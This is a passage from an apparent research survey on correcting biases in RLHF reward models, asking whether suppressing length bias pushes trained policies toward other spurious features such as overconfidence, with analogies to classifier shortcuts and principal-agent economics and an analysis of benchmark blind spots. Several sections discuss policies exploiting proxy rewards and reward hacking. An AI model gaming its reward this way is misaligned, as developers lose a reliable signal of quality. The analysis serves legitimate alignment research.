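None of these five establishes substitution, because none tracked the off-target features needed to distinguish it from overcorrection. The count also makes the methods look worse than their overall results suggest, because one bad setting is enough to place a work in the first group. Calibration improved all four policies in its original DPO experiment, and the probe improved four of five cases on AlpacaEval.

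One of the twelve works with gains did measure a possible side effect. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on examples designed to separate causes of quality from superficial features. Under best-of-N selection, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected reward model at every N they tested. If that increase is real and refusal counts as spurious, the result is a contaminated success. But the increase is small, and they reported no uncertainty estimate for it.

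The survey cannot show how common substitution is, because a work can lack evidence of a clean success even if no substitution occurred. If a work reports a higher win rate but no confidence measurements, its policy may have become more overconfident, become less overconfident or not changed. None of the 30 works measured the optimised policy's expressed confidence, so they neither support nor contradict the GRPO result. The 12 works with gains do provide evidence that corrections can improve the quality measures researchers use, although researchers are also more likely to publish a new method when it works.

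## Does the same thing happen outside reward models?

Researchers saw a similar pattern in image classifiers before anyone named it in reward models, and economists had developed a closely related theory of workers' pay by 1991. A later theorem covers rewards that omit something people value. Comparing these cases helps show when weakening one part of a reward must change something else.

### Image classifiers with two shortcuts

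A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, such as recognising a boat by the water around it. Most research on removing shortcuts assumed that a dataset contained only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a dataset contains several.

Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95 per cent of training images. An urban car usually appears somewhere like an alley, next to an object such as a fire hydrant, while a country car might appear on a forest road next to a cow. Among cars of the same type, background and object are independent, so both fail to match the car in only 0.25 per cent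 of training images.

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy dropped from its level on a mix of images like that in training when the background, the object or both were misleading. An ordinary classifier was 97.6 per cent accurate on that mix. They then tried methods that use labels for the shortcuts. One of these, group DRO, gives more weight to the groups of images on which the classifier does worst. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

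| Training method | Shortcuts labelled in training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DI | background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| DI | object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
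| DI | both | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

When both methods had labels for only one shortcut, they nearly eliminated the errors that shortcut caused but at least doubled the drop in accuracy from the other shortcut. When they had labels for both, neither drop grew, although accuracy on the training mix fell to about 90 per cent. Correcting for only one shortcut still helped on images where both shortcuts were misleading.

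Some methods that used no shortcut labels also avoided the problem. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, slightly reduced all three drops. A regularisation method called SD cut the drop from misleading objects to 3.6 points and left the drop from misleading backgrounds almost unchanged. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, did much worse, with a 45-point drop from misleading backgrounds.

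Another group of methods infers the shortcut labels from a partly trained classifier. With one of these methods, EIIL, the length of that training determined which shortcut got worse. After one pass through the data, the classifier's predictions matched the background 83 per cent of the time and the object 61 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. Misleading objects became more harmful (24.7 points) when EIIL used the classifier from the first pass, and misleading backgrounds did (21.5 points) when it used the one from the second.

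### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points.

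The paper reports that correcting for background or texture made classifiers rely more on the watermark. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on carton images by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 points after either correction. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points after ordinary training, 25.0 after the background correction and 25.9 after the texture correction. UrbanCars is much stronger evidence that correcting one shortcut can make another worse.

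The paper's remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of a shared network. One layer learns from images with altered backgrounds, another from images with altered textures, and so on. An additional layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and uses that estimate to weight the predictions. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy drops to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both, while accuracy on the training mix stayed at 96.7 per cent. On ImageNet, the drop from the watermark fell to 6.2 points, and the texture and background measures also improved. The method needs no labels for individual images, but developers must know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

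### Why the other shortcut gets worse

Later work repeated the warning but did not explain the effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once, but says the effects of their interactions are unknown.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) derived an exact condition for a simple linear classifier. In this model, a cue that matches the label with probability ρ has strength log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or about 2.9 for a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time. The classifier is right if the cues that point to the correct label have more combined strength than the misleading ones.

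Suppose the car's own appearance has a strength of 2, as it would if it identified the type 88 per cent of the time. If the background is misleading and the object is helpful, the total is 2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2, and the classifier is right. A correction that removes the object's influence leaves 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, and the classifier is wrong. The background has the same weight as before, but the object no longer offsets it. If the car's appearance had a strength of 4, the total after the correction would be 1.1, which is still positive, so the classifier would still be right. In general, removing a helpful cue causes an error exactly when the total was positive and no larger than that cue's strength.

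Confidence rose in the linear model of a language-model policy for a similar reason, even though its weight did not change. However, Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst group of images cannot fall as the correction covers more shortcuts, as long as the correction never alters the object the classifier is meant to recognise. This guarantee does not extend to true reward, because removing a reward for length can lower quality when longer responses tend to be better.

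Experiments with photographs mostly agree with the theory. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 per cent with the background correction and 85.8 per cent with the watermark correction. Correcting for both raised it to 98.2 per cent. On UrbanCars, replacing both backgrounds and objects closed all three gaps that Li and colleagues had measured.

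In a test with four artificial shortcuts, extending a correction to another cue lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on images whose misleading cues were all already covered. The theory had predicted no change. Alavi attributes the drop to images in which the animal was hard to recognise and the remaining shortcuts had supplied the right answer. The paper is a recent preprint, and by Alavi's account its proofs and experiments relied heavily on AI tools, so the theory needs independent checking. The photographic results nevertheless match the pattern in UrbanCars.

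### Paying a worker for several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of this kind of problem in economics. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer can pay only for results it can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

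With two tasks, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂, which have a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). If the employer pays α₁ and α₂ per unit of measured effort, the worker maximises

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁, t₂).

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also includes measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk. Both affect which pay rates the employer should offer, but with linear pay, neither changes how much effort the worker chooses at given rates.

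A simple quadratic cost shows how the tasks interact:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂, with k between −1 and 1.

The term k·t₁t₂ is the cross term. If k is positive, effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly, so the tasks compete. If k is negative, effort on one makes the other easier. The worker increases each effort until its marginal cost equals its pay rate, so α₁ = t₁ + kt₂ and α₂ = t₂ + kt₁. Solving these equations gives

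t₁ = (α₁ − kα₂)/(1 − k²) and t₂ = (α₂ − kα₁)/(1 − k²).

Now let both rates start at 1, and let the employer cut the rate for task 1 to 0.8.

| Cross term k | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0.67 → 0.40 | 0.67 → 0.80 |
| 0 (tasks are independent) | 1.00 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| −0.5 (tasks support each other) | 2.00 → 1.73 | 2.00 → 1.87 |

The same pay cut raises effort on the second task, leaves it alone or lowers it, depending on the sign of k.

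Much of the 1991 paper deals with an extreme kind of competition between tasks, in which the worker's cost depends only on total effort. The worker then puts all paid effort into whichever task pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would draw the builder's attention away from careful work, which the homeowner cannot measure. If the house is worth little without careful work, the best contract pays a fixed price.

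In this theory, an employer may weaken one reward to shift effort to another task. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly but cannot measure task 2, and the worker does some of task 2 without pay. If a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer, the best rate for task 1 in the quadratic example is 1 − k. With k = 0.5, the employer should pay only half of what the work is worth, because a higher rate would take too much effort away from task 2. In bias substitution, a policy responds in the same kind of way, but developers do not want more of the second feature.

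The evidence in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is indirect. They cite a finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it shows which contracts firms choose, not how workers move effort between tasks.

### Feature correlation as a cost

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems, with the system's designer as employer and the trained system as worker. For the linear model of a policy, the correspondence is exact. Training rewards shifts in the average features and charges β times the KL divergence. With only two features, length and confidence, whose correlation is ρ, the cost of shifting their averages by m₁ and m₂ is

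β(m₁² + m₂² − 2ρm₁m₂) / [2(1 − ρ²)].

The cross term has the opposite sign to the correlation. If longer responses tend to be less confident, ρ is negative, the cross term is positive, and the two features compete as two tasks do. When β equals 1 − ρ², the formula matches the worker's cost with k = −ρ. A correlation of −0.5 therefore corresponds to the first row of the table, where cutting one reward raises the other activity, and +0.5 corresponds to the last row.

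However, the cross terms have different origins. A worker's tasks often compete because time and attention are limited, but the features of a response need not draw on a shared supply of effort. Length and confidence compete only if long, confident responses are rare in the reference policy's output, which can vary with the prompt and the starting model.

With three or more tasks, the cross term for one pair is not enough to predict the response, because two tasks with no cross term can still affect each other through a third. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula accounts for this by inverting the whole matrix of the cost function's second derivatives. In the linear model of a policy, that inverse is the feature covariance matrix divided by β. The correlation between length and confidence already includes any indirect links through other features, so it predicts how confidence will respond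 to a change in the length reward.

### Rewards that omit something valuable

Economic theory also influenced work on rewards that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared such rewards with contracts that cannot cover every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examined when optimising an incomplete reward must eventually do harm.

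They describe the state of the world by L attributes and make these assumptions:

- People value every attribute, so utility is continuous and rises with each one.
- The attributes share limited resources. A continuous constraint function C also rises with each attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
- The proxy reward rises continuously with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
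- Optimisation continues until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is no such value.

If the process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards.

This is not always harmful, since the gains may outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that harm is guaranteed if and only if, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the state impossible or undesirable. Optimisation then eventually brings utility down to any chosen level or below, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, for example,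 when each attribute's benefit relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and the constraint also meet two technical conditions.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and engagement each start at 3, and diversity and well-being each start at 6.4, so utility is 18.8. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, optimisation can first raise both to 5 while diversity and well-being fall to 5, which increases utility to 20. It then continues until revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero, which reduces utility to 14.1. The loss stops there because diversity and well-being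 cannot fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can fall much further.

### A fixed proxy and an edited one

Like the work on over-optimisation, the theorem concerns a fixed proxy, not one that developers have edited. Lamparth and colleagues make this distinction when they cite the theorem as one of the closest formal precedents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also differs in having no spurious features, because they assume that people value every attribute. Deleting revenue from the recommendation system's reward would raise engagement quality from 7.1 to 10, because the freed resources would go to engagement. A bias correction might shift resources in much the same way, but here the designers would have deleted something they wanted, and the total would fall to 10.

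Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider changing the proxy as a remedy. In one version of their model, a person regularly updates the reward to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each step then provably improves utility, provided the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. The person must also know how much each attribute currently matters, and developers correcting a reward model usually do not. So the result shows that editing a proxy need not cause harm, but it does not provide a method for correcting length bias.

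The recommendation example resembles training a language model at a constant KL divergence. When features are uncorrelated, a constant divergence limits the sum of their squared shifts, which has the same form as the recommendation system's constraint. If length no longer shifts, another rewarded feature must shift further, but that feature may be quality rather than another bias.

### When must a correction move something else?

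| Setting | What changes | What causes the trade-off | Does weakening one part always affect another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with several shortcuts | Which images the classifier gets wrong | The cues jointly determine one prediction | No, only if the removed cue was tipping the result |
| Worker with several tasks | Effort on each task | The cross term in the cost of effort | No, not if the tasks are independent |
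| Reward that omits attributes | Resources given to each attribute | A shared limit on what is possible | The theorem does not cover this, but it happens in the recommendation example |
| Language-model policy (linear model) | Average features of responses | Correlation within prompts, or a fixed KL divergence | No at constant β, yes at fixed KL, though the change may be in quality |

None of these cases supports a general law that suppressing one bias brings out another. When features share a limit, suppressing one can force a reallocation, but the gain may go to something useful rather than to another bias. Without such a limit, the effect depends on how the particular features interact, and weakening one can reduce the other.

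The large shifts in UrbanCars are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in language models. Li and colleagues designed both shortcuts to predict the label 95 per cent of the time, so removing either one took away a strong cue. In current reward models, length often accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt. Removing only that 1 per cent should usually cause a much smaller shift.

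## Can a reward-model benchmark detect bias substitution?

Li and colleagues could show that correcting one shortcut strengthened another because they tested the trained classifier on images where the second shortcut was misleading. Developers who correct a reward model often test only the reward model, on a benchmark of fixed prompts and responses, before any policy has trained on the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark of this kind can always distinguish a correction that causes bias substitution from one that doesn't, even if it includes the true reward of every response.

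### Audit data and the policy's own responses

The usual benchmark score is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. During RLHF, however, the reward model scores only the responses that the current policy writes to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading when these prompts and responses differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

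That warning applies to any reward model. Corrections add another problem because developers also use audit data to estimate how much to remove. After the projection described earlier, a regression on the same data will always give length a weight of zero, regardless of how the correction affects a policy.

A policy can still shift when the regression is right, as in the linear model. If the reward is not linear in the features, the weights can also differ between the audit data and the policy-induced distribution (the responses the policy produces after optimisation). For example, the weight on length may be zero on the audit data but not on the policy's responses.

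### One benchmark result, four outcomes

The proof uses the linear model. True reward equals quality, while the proxy gives a weight of 1 to each of length, confidence and quality. These three features are uncorrelated in the audit data. Developers estimate the weight on length correctly and subtract the length term, which leaves a reward for confidence and quality.

Suppose four teams use this reward model, each with a different reference policy. The four policies have the same feature means and variances, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all of them. They differ only in how length correlates with confidence (ρ₁₂) and with quality (ρ₁₃). Removing the weight on length changes average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and average true reward by −ρ₁₃/β. The table uses β = 4 and, for policy C, ρ₁₃ = 0.1, although the proof allows any small positive value of ρ₁₃ there.

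| Reference policy | ρ₁₂ (length and confidence) | ρ₁₃ (length and quality) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Clean success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.125 | −0.025 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

All four teams would get the same benchmark result, because they share the audit responses, the original reward and the corrected one. This holds for accuracy, pairwise win rates, correlations, regression weights and any combination of them. A larger benchmark would not change this, since the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the distribution the audit data come from.

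Knowing the true reward of every audit response does not help either. A perfect judge could establish from the audit data that only quality matters and that length is worth nothing, and this is equally true for all four teams. But the judge could not establish whether a given policy's longer responses tend to be better, as they are for policy D, or worse, as they are for policy A. Removing the length reward lowers quality in the first case and raises it in the second. Which case applies depends on how the policy writes, not on the value of any particular response.

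The theorem assumes bounded rewards, but normally distributed features are unbounded, so Lamparth and colleagues cut off the reference distributions far from the mean. The zeros in the table remain exact and the other changes keep their signs.

The outcome for policy C counts as substitution even though the second bias has shrunk, as in the simulations described earlier. The proof also works when the second bias grows. Setting ρ₁₂ to −0.5 and ρ₁₃ to 0.3 turns policy C into the earlier worked example, where the correction doubles the rise in confidence and lowers quality. The audit data can stay the same, so the benchmark would miss this substitution too.

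### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem shows that four such policies can exist, but not how often each outcome occurs. If the starting models that developers use have similar correlations, a benchmark could predict the outcome well most of the time, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

The proof also holds the benchmark fixed while varying the reference policy. This fairly describes public leaderboards, which give a reward model one score even though different teams will use it to train different models. A single team has more information because it can sample responses from its own starting model.

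If the audit responses come from the reference policy and the team knows β, it can estimate the outcome without training anything. The team weights each sampled response by exp(r/β), as in the closed form for the optimal policy, and divides by the sum of the weights for the same prompt. It then uses these weights to average confidence and true reward. Comparing the averages under the original and corrected rewards gives an estimate of how the correction would change confidence and true reward. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on audit data that differ from the reference policy's responses, and that reweighting is possible when the data do not differ.

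The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces. In the linear model, if the optimum lies at a KL divergence of K from the reference policy, the weighted sample carries about as much information as an ordinary sample exp(−2K) times its size. In the worked example, with the original reward and β = 4, K is 0.081 and 1,000 weighted responses are equivalent to about 850 ordinary ones. At β = 1, K is 1.3 and they are equivalent to 74. At β = 0.5, K is 5.2 and 100,000 weighted responses are equivalent to about three.

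Reweighting also estimates the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. In the GRPO runs with a length penalty, β was 0.02, so a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's weight by exp(50). The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, much like best-of-N selection. Yet training without a penalty barely changed the policy's length or confidence, so a reweighted sample could have predicted much larger shifts than training produced.

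### Rankings do not depend on reward scale

Many benchmarks use only the order in which a reward model ranks responses, so they also fail to measure the size of reward differences, even when the reference policy is fixed. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same, so accuracy and pairwise win rates do not change, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

A change of scale can be enough to change the outcome of a correction. In the worked example, the plain correction is harmful substitution because quality falls from 0.325 to 0.25 while confidence rises. If developers multiply the corrected reward by 1.4, it still ranks every pair of responses in the same order. Quality now ends at 0.35, above its level under the original reward, and confidence also ends at 0.35. The outcome has become a contaminated success. (The linear model has no over-optimisation, so it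 probably flatters the larger scale.)

Some versions of GRPO divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which removes the effect of a uniform change of scale. A correction that stretches only part of the scale also preserves rankings, but it can change the advantages. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 3 before a correction and 1, 2 and 10 after it. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the middle response an advantage of 0 before and −0.58 after, so training now discourages a response that it previously neither encouraged nor discouraged.

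This blind spot is easier to fix than the first. Audit data contain the scores as well as their order, so a benchmark could report how much the scores vary before and after a correction.

### What information would be enough?

In a companion theorem, Lamparth and colleagues add two sets of responses to the benchmark's inputs, one from the policy optimised on the original reward and one from the policy optimised on the corrected reward. They prove that these inputs, together with the true reward and a list of the spurious features, are enough to classify the outcome.

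The result follows almost directly from the definitions. Each outcome is defined by whether average true reward rises and whether the average of any off-target spurious feature changes. Anyone who can compute those averages for both policies can therefore determine the outcome. The proof only needs to check that the averages are finite and that no case fits two definitions.

The theorem is more useful for showing what a test requires, and some of those requirements are hard to meet. In the GRPO experiment, for example, accuracy on trivia questions had to stand in for true reward. The list of spurious features may also be incomplete. If the policy shifts onto an unlisted feature, harmful substitution will look like overcorrection, and a contaminated success will look like a clean one. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

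Comparing averages can also hide shifts, since a policy that became more confident on half of its questions and less confident on the other half could show no change on average. Researchers need a threshold for what counts as a shift, because measured changes are almost never exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues suggest one based on sampling error and count a shift in any single feature as redirection, without adjusting for the number of features. They chose this rule to avoid missing cases of substitution, but it produces false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5 per cent error rate for each, at least one would appear to shift by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

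The classification needs only the two policies, so it also works for methods such as DPO that train without a separate reward model. The impossibility theorem extends to DPO if developers subtract the correction from the reward that a trained policy implies, and if adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not affect the benchmark. Many DPO corrections instead change the training loss or the preference data. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for these corrections but do not prove it.

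### Audit data can reverse a correction

Audit data determine the size and direction of a correction, as well as measuring it. In the earlier simulation where the reward includes both length and its square, a regression on mostly short responses gave a negative weight on length.

More generally, if the average length of the audit responses lies m standard deviations from the reference policy's average, the estimated weight is

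g₁ = 1 + 2m + s(m − m³)/(1 + sm²), where s = 1/(1 − ρ₁₂² − ρ₁₃²).

In the simulation, length has a correlation of 0.3 with the second spurious feature and 0.2 with quality, and β = 4. The rows below differ only in the average length of the audit responses. The changes in length follow from the paper's formulas.

| Average length of audit responses | Estimated weight on length | Change in length | Change in second feature | Change in true reward | Outcome |
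|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.40 | +0.70 | +0.21 | +0.14 | Contaminated success |
| −0.35 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | No effect |
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.10 | Harmful bias substitution |

Two of the corrections have an effect. After either one, a regression on the audit data used to fit that correction would give length a weight of zero. Yet one correction makes the policy's responses longer and the other makes them shorter.

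The first row also shows a gap in the classification, which does not depend on whether the targeted feature moved in the intended direction. Training on the original reward had already made responses 0.75 standard deviations longer than the reference policy's, and the correction nearly doubles that difference. It still counts as a success because longer responses tend to be better here, so true reward rises. If length were uncorrelated with the second feature, the correction would count as a clean success.

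Centring the projection, so that it compares responses within each prompt, does not solve the problem. The simulation has only one prompt, and centring removes the last term of the formula, leaving 1 + 2m. With m = −1.5, the estimated weight becomes −2, further from the +1 that developers would find among the reference policy's own responses.

Real audit sets also differ in who labelled them. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Findeis and colleagues of two collections of human preferences. A rule that favoured neutral responses over informative ones matched 58 per cent of the relevant choices in one collection and 41 per cent in the other, so neutrality would appear rewarded in the first and penalised in the second. Experts can disagree too. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same rubric, and their agreement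 was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists used incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging more ratings might not resolve the disagreement.

### What current benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), has 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one chosen response and three rejected ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. A third benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether reward models respond to subtle changes in content and resist biases towards style, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

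The main scores of all three benchmarks depend only on fixed responses, so the impossibility theorem applies to them. The benchmarks can still detect some side effects. If developers correct for length by retraining the reward model, they may accidentally increase its weight on another feature, and a test of style biases could reveal this. But such a test would have shown no change in the worked example, where the weight on confidence stayed the same.

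Length-controlled AlpacaEval falls outside the theorem because it scores a trained policy's own responses, so it can register a loss of quality that appears only after optimisation. However, it reports a win rate without measuring off-target features, so it cannot show whether a higher win rate is a clean or contaminated success, or whether a lower one comes from substitution or overcorrection. Its length adjustment does not correct for confidence, so if the judge prefers confident wording, a shift towards confidence could raise the win rate. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' responses, also reports no off-target features.

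### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

A benchmark cannot guarantee the outcome of training, but its scores might be a good guide on average. Several studies have compared reward models' accuracy with the quality of the policies trained on them. None of these studies corrected a reward for one feature and then tracked the other features, so they test whether benchmarks predict policy quality but not whether benchmarks detect substitution.

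In an early comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four reward models. At each of two sizes, 13 and 70 billion parameters, they trained one model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of datasets that included it. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and separately to choose the best of several responses from that policy before PPO training.

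| Reward model | RewardBench score | Average with best-of-N | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, and the one with the lowest score produced the second-best policy. But all four policies improved on the starting model's average of 56.8, and their averages lie within 1.2 points of each other, so their order may partly reflect chance. The PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the two reward models trained only on that dataset produced the two best policies. A close match between the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts may therefore have mattered more than the reward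 model's general accuracy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how accuracy was measured strongly affected how well it predicted policy performance. Wen, Lou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to over-optimisation, which accuracy does not fully capture. Their result is compatible with the theorem but does not require any shift from one bias to another.

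RewardBench 2 is a better guide to best-of-N selection, where Malik and colleagues found that it gives a strong signal. This is plausible because best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, which accuracy also measures. For PPO, they found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, and that results depended on the training setup. Lamparth and colleagues cite them as finding that high scores may not carry over when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model in their own setup rather than just using the finished model.

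Benchmark designers can also choose measures by how well they predict the results of real training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) computed 12 metrics across 12 domains and compared them with the results of a full RLHF experiment, in which people on a crowdsourced platform judged the trained models. They built the benchmark because running full training for every reward model would be prohibitively expensive. This approach could improve predictions of which policies people prefer, but it would not reveal whether a policy had become more overconfident. If people prefer confident answers, the metrics that best predict their judgements could favour reward models that encourage such answers.

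## What could remove a bias without moving it elsewhere?

Testing a remedy requires training a policy with it and checking how the policy behaves, because a benchmark can miss a shift from one feature to another. Published remedies change the reward model, the comparisons it learns from, or the optimiser. Few of their developers checked the trained policy for side effects beyond length and general quality.

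A penalty or curve that depends only on length has a built-in limit. Suppose developers subtract some function h of length from the reward and keep β the same. By the closed form for the optimal policy, the probability of a response after the correction, divided by its probability before, is

π′(y | x) / π(y | x) = exp(−h(length of y)/β) · Z(x)/Z′(x).

For a given prompt, this ratio depends only on length. The correction changes how often the policy writes responses of each length, but not what it writes at that length. If its 100-word responses are more confident than its 200-word ones, writing more of the former and fewer of the latter raises average confidence. A different curve would not remove this association between length and confidence.

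Training can stop well short of this optimum. At the optimum for the strongest penalty in the GRPO experiment, each extra token would make a response about 55 times less likely than without the penalty, so almost only the shortest responses would remain. But the trained policies averaged 170 tokens. A policy that hasn't reached the optimum may also change what it writes at a given length.

### Separating length from quality

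Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, introduced Odin, the reward model with separate outputs for length and quality that Bu and colleagues later tested. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which response people chose. An extra term in the training loss,

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length),

moves the correlation with length out of the quality score and into the length score. Another term keeps the weights of the two layers close to orthogonal. Developers discard the length layer before they train a policy.

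On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. But the training loss uses correlations across batches, which mix responses to different prompts, and a preference for length remained within pairs. When people had preferred the shorter response, Odin's quality score was still higher for the longer one 55 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary reward model. People chose the longer response in 66 per cent of pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model favoured the longer response in about 78 per cent of all pairs and Odin in about 73 per cent.

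Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no critic. They compared policies with similar average lengths because their judge, GPT-4, might favour longer responses. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, Odin's policies scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward, even one with a length penalty. Eight students who rated responses also preferred Odin's. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning held steady or rose slightly. These tests would not reveal a change in expressed confidence or sycophancy. Bu and colleagues later found no advantage for Odin in their own comparison.

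Even perfect separation would not rule out substitution. In the earlier worked example, leaving a weight of 0.2 on length makes the reward exactly uncorrelated with length among the reference policy's responses. Training on this reward still raises confidence, and quality falls from 0.325 to 0.265.

### Correcting several biases at once

If developers know that the reward favours both length and confidence, they can remove both biases. The table continues the worked example, with β adjusted in the last two columns so that every policy has the same KL divergence as the one trained on the original reward.

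| Weights removed | Confidence, same β | Quality, same β | Confidence, same KL | Quality, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Length | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Length and confidence | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.403 |

With both weights removed, the reward equals the true reward. Quality at the same β is still lower than under the original reward, because the corrected reward is smaller and moves the policy less. At the same KL divergence, quality is as high as possible.

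In the linear model, the gain in quality at a given KL divergence is

(correlation between reward and quality) · √(2 · KL),

where the correlation is among the reference policy's responses to one prompt and quality is in standard deviations. A correction helps at equal KL exactly when it raises this correlation. Here, removing only the length weight lowers it from 0.81 to 0.71, while removing both raises it to 1.

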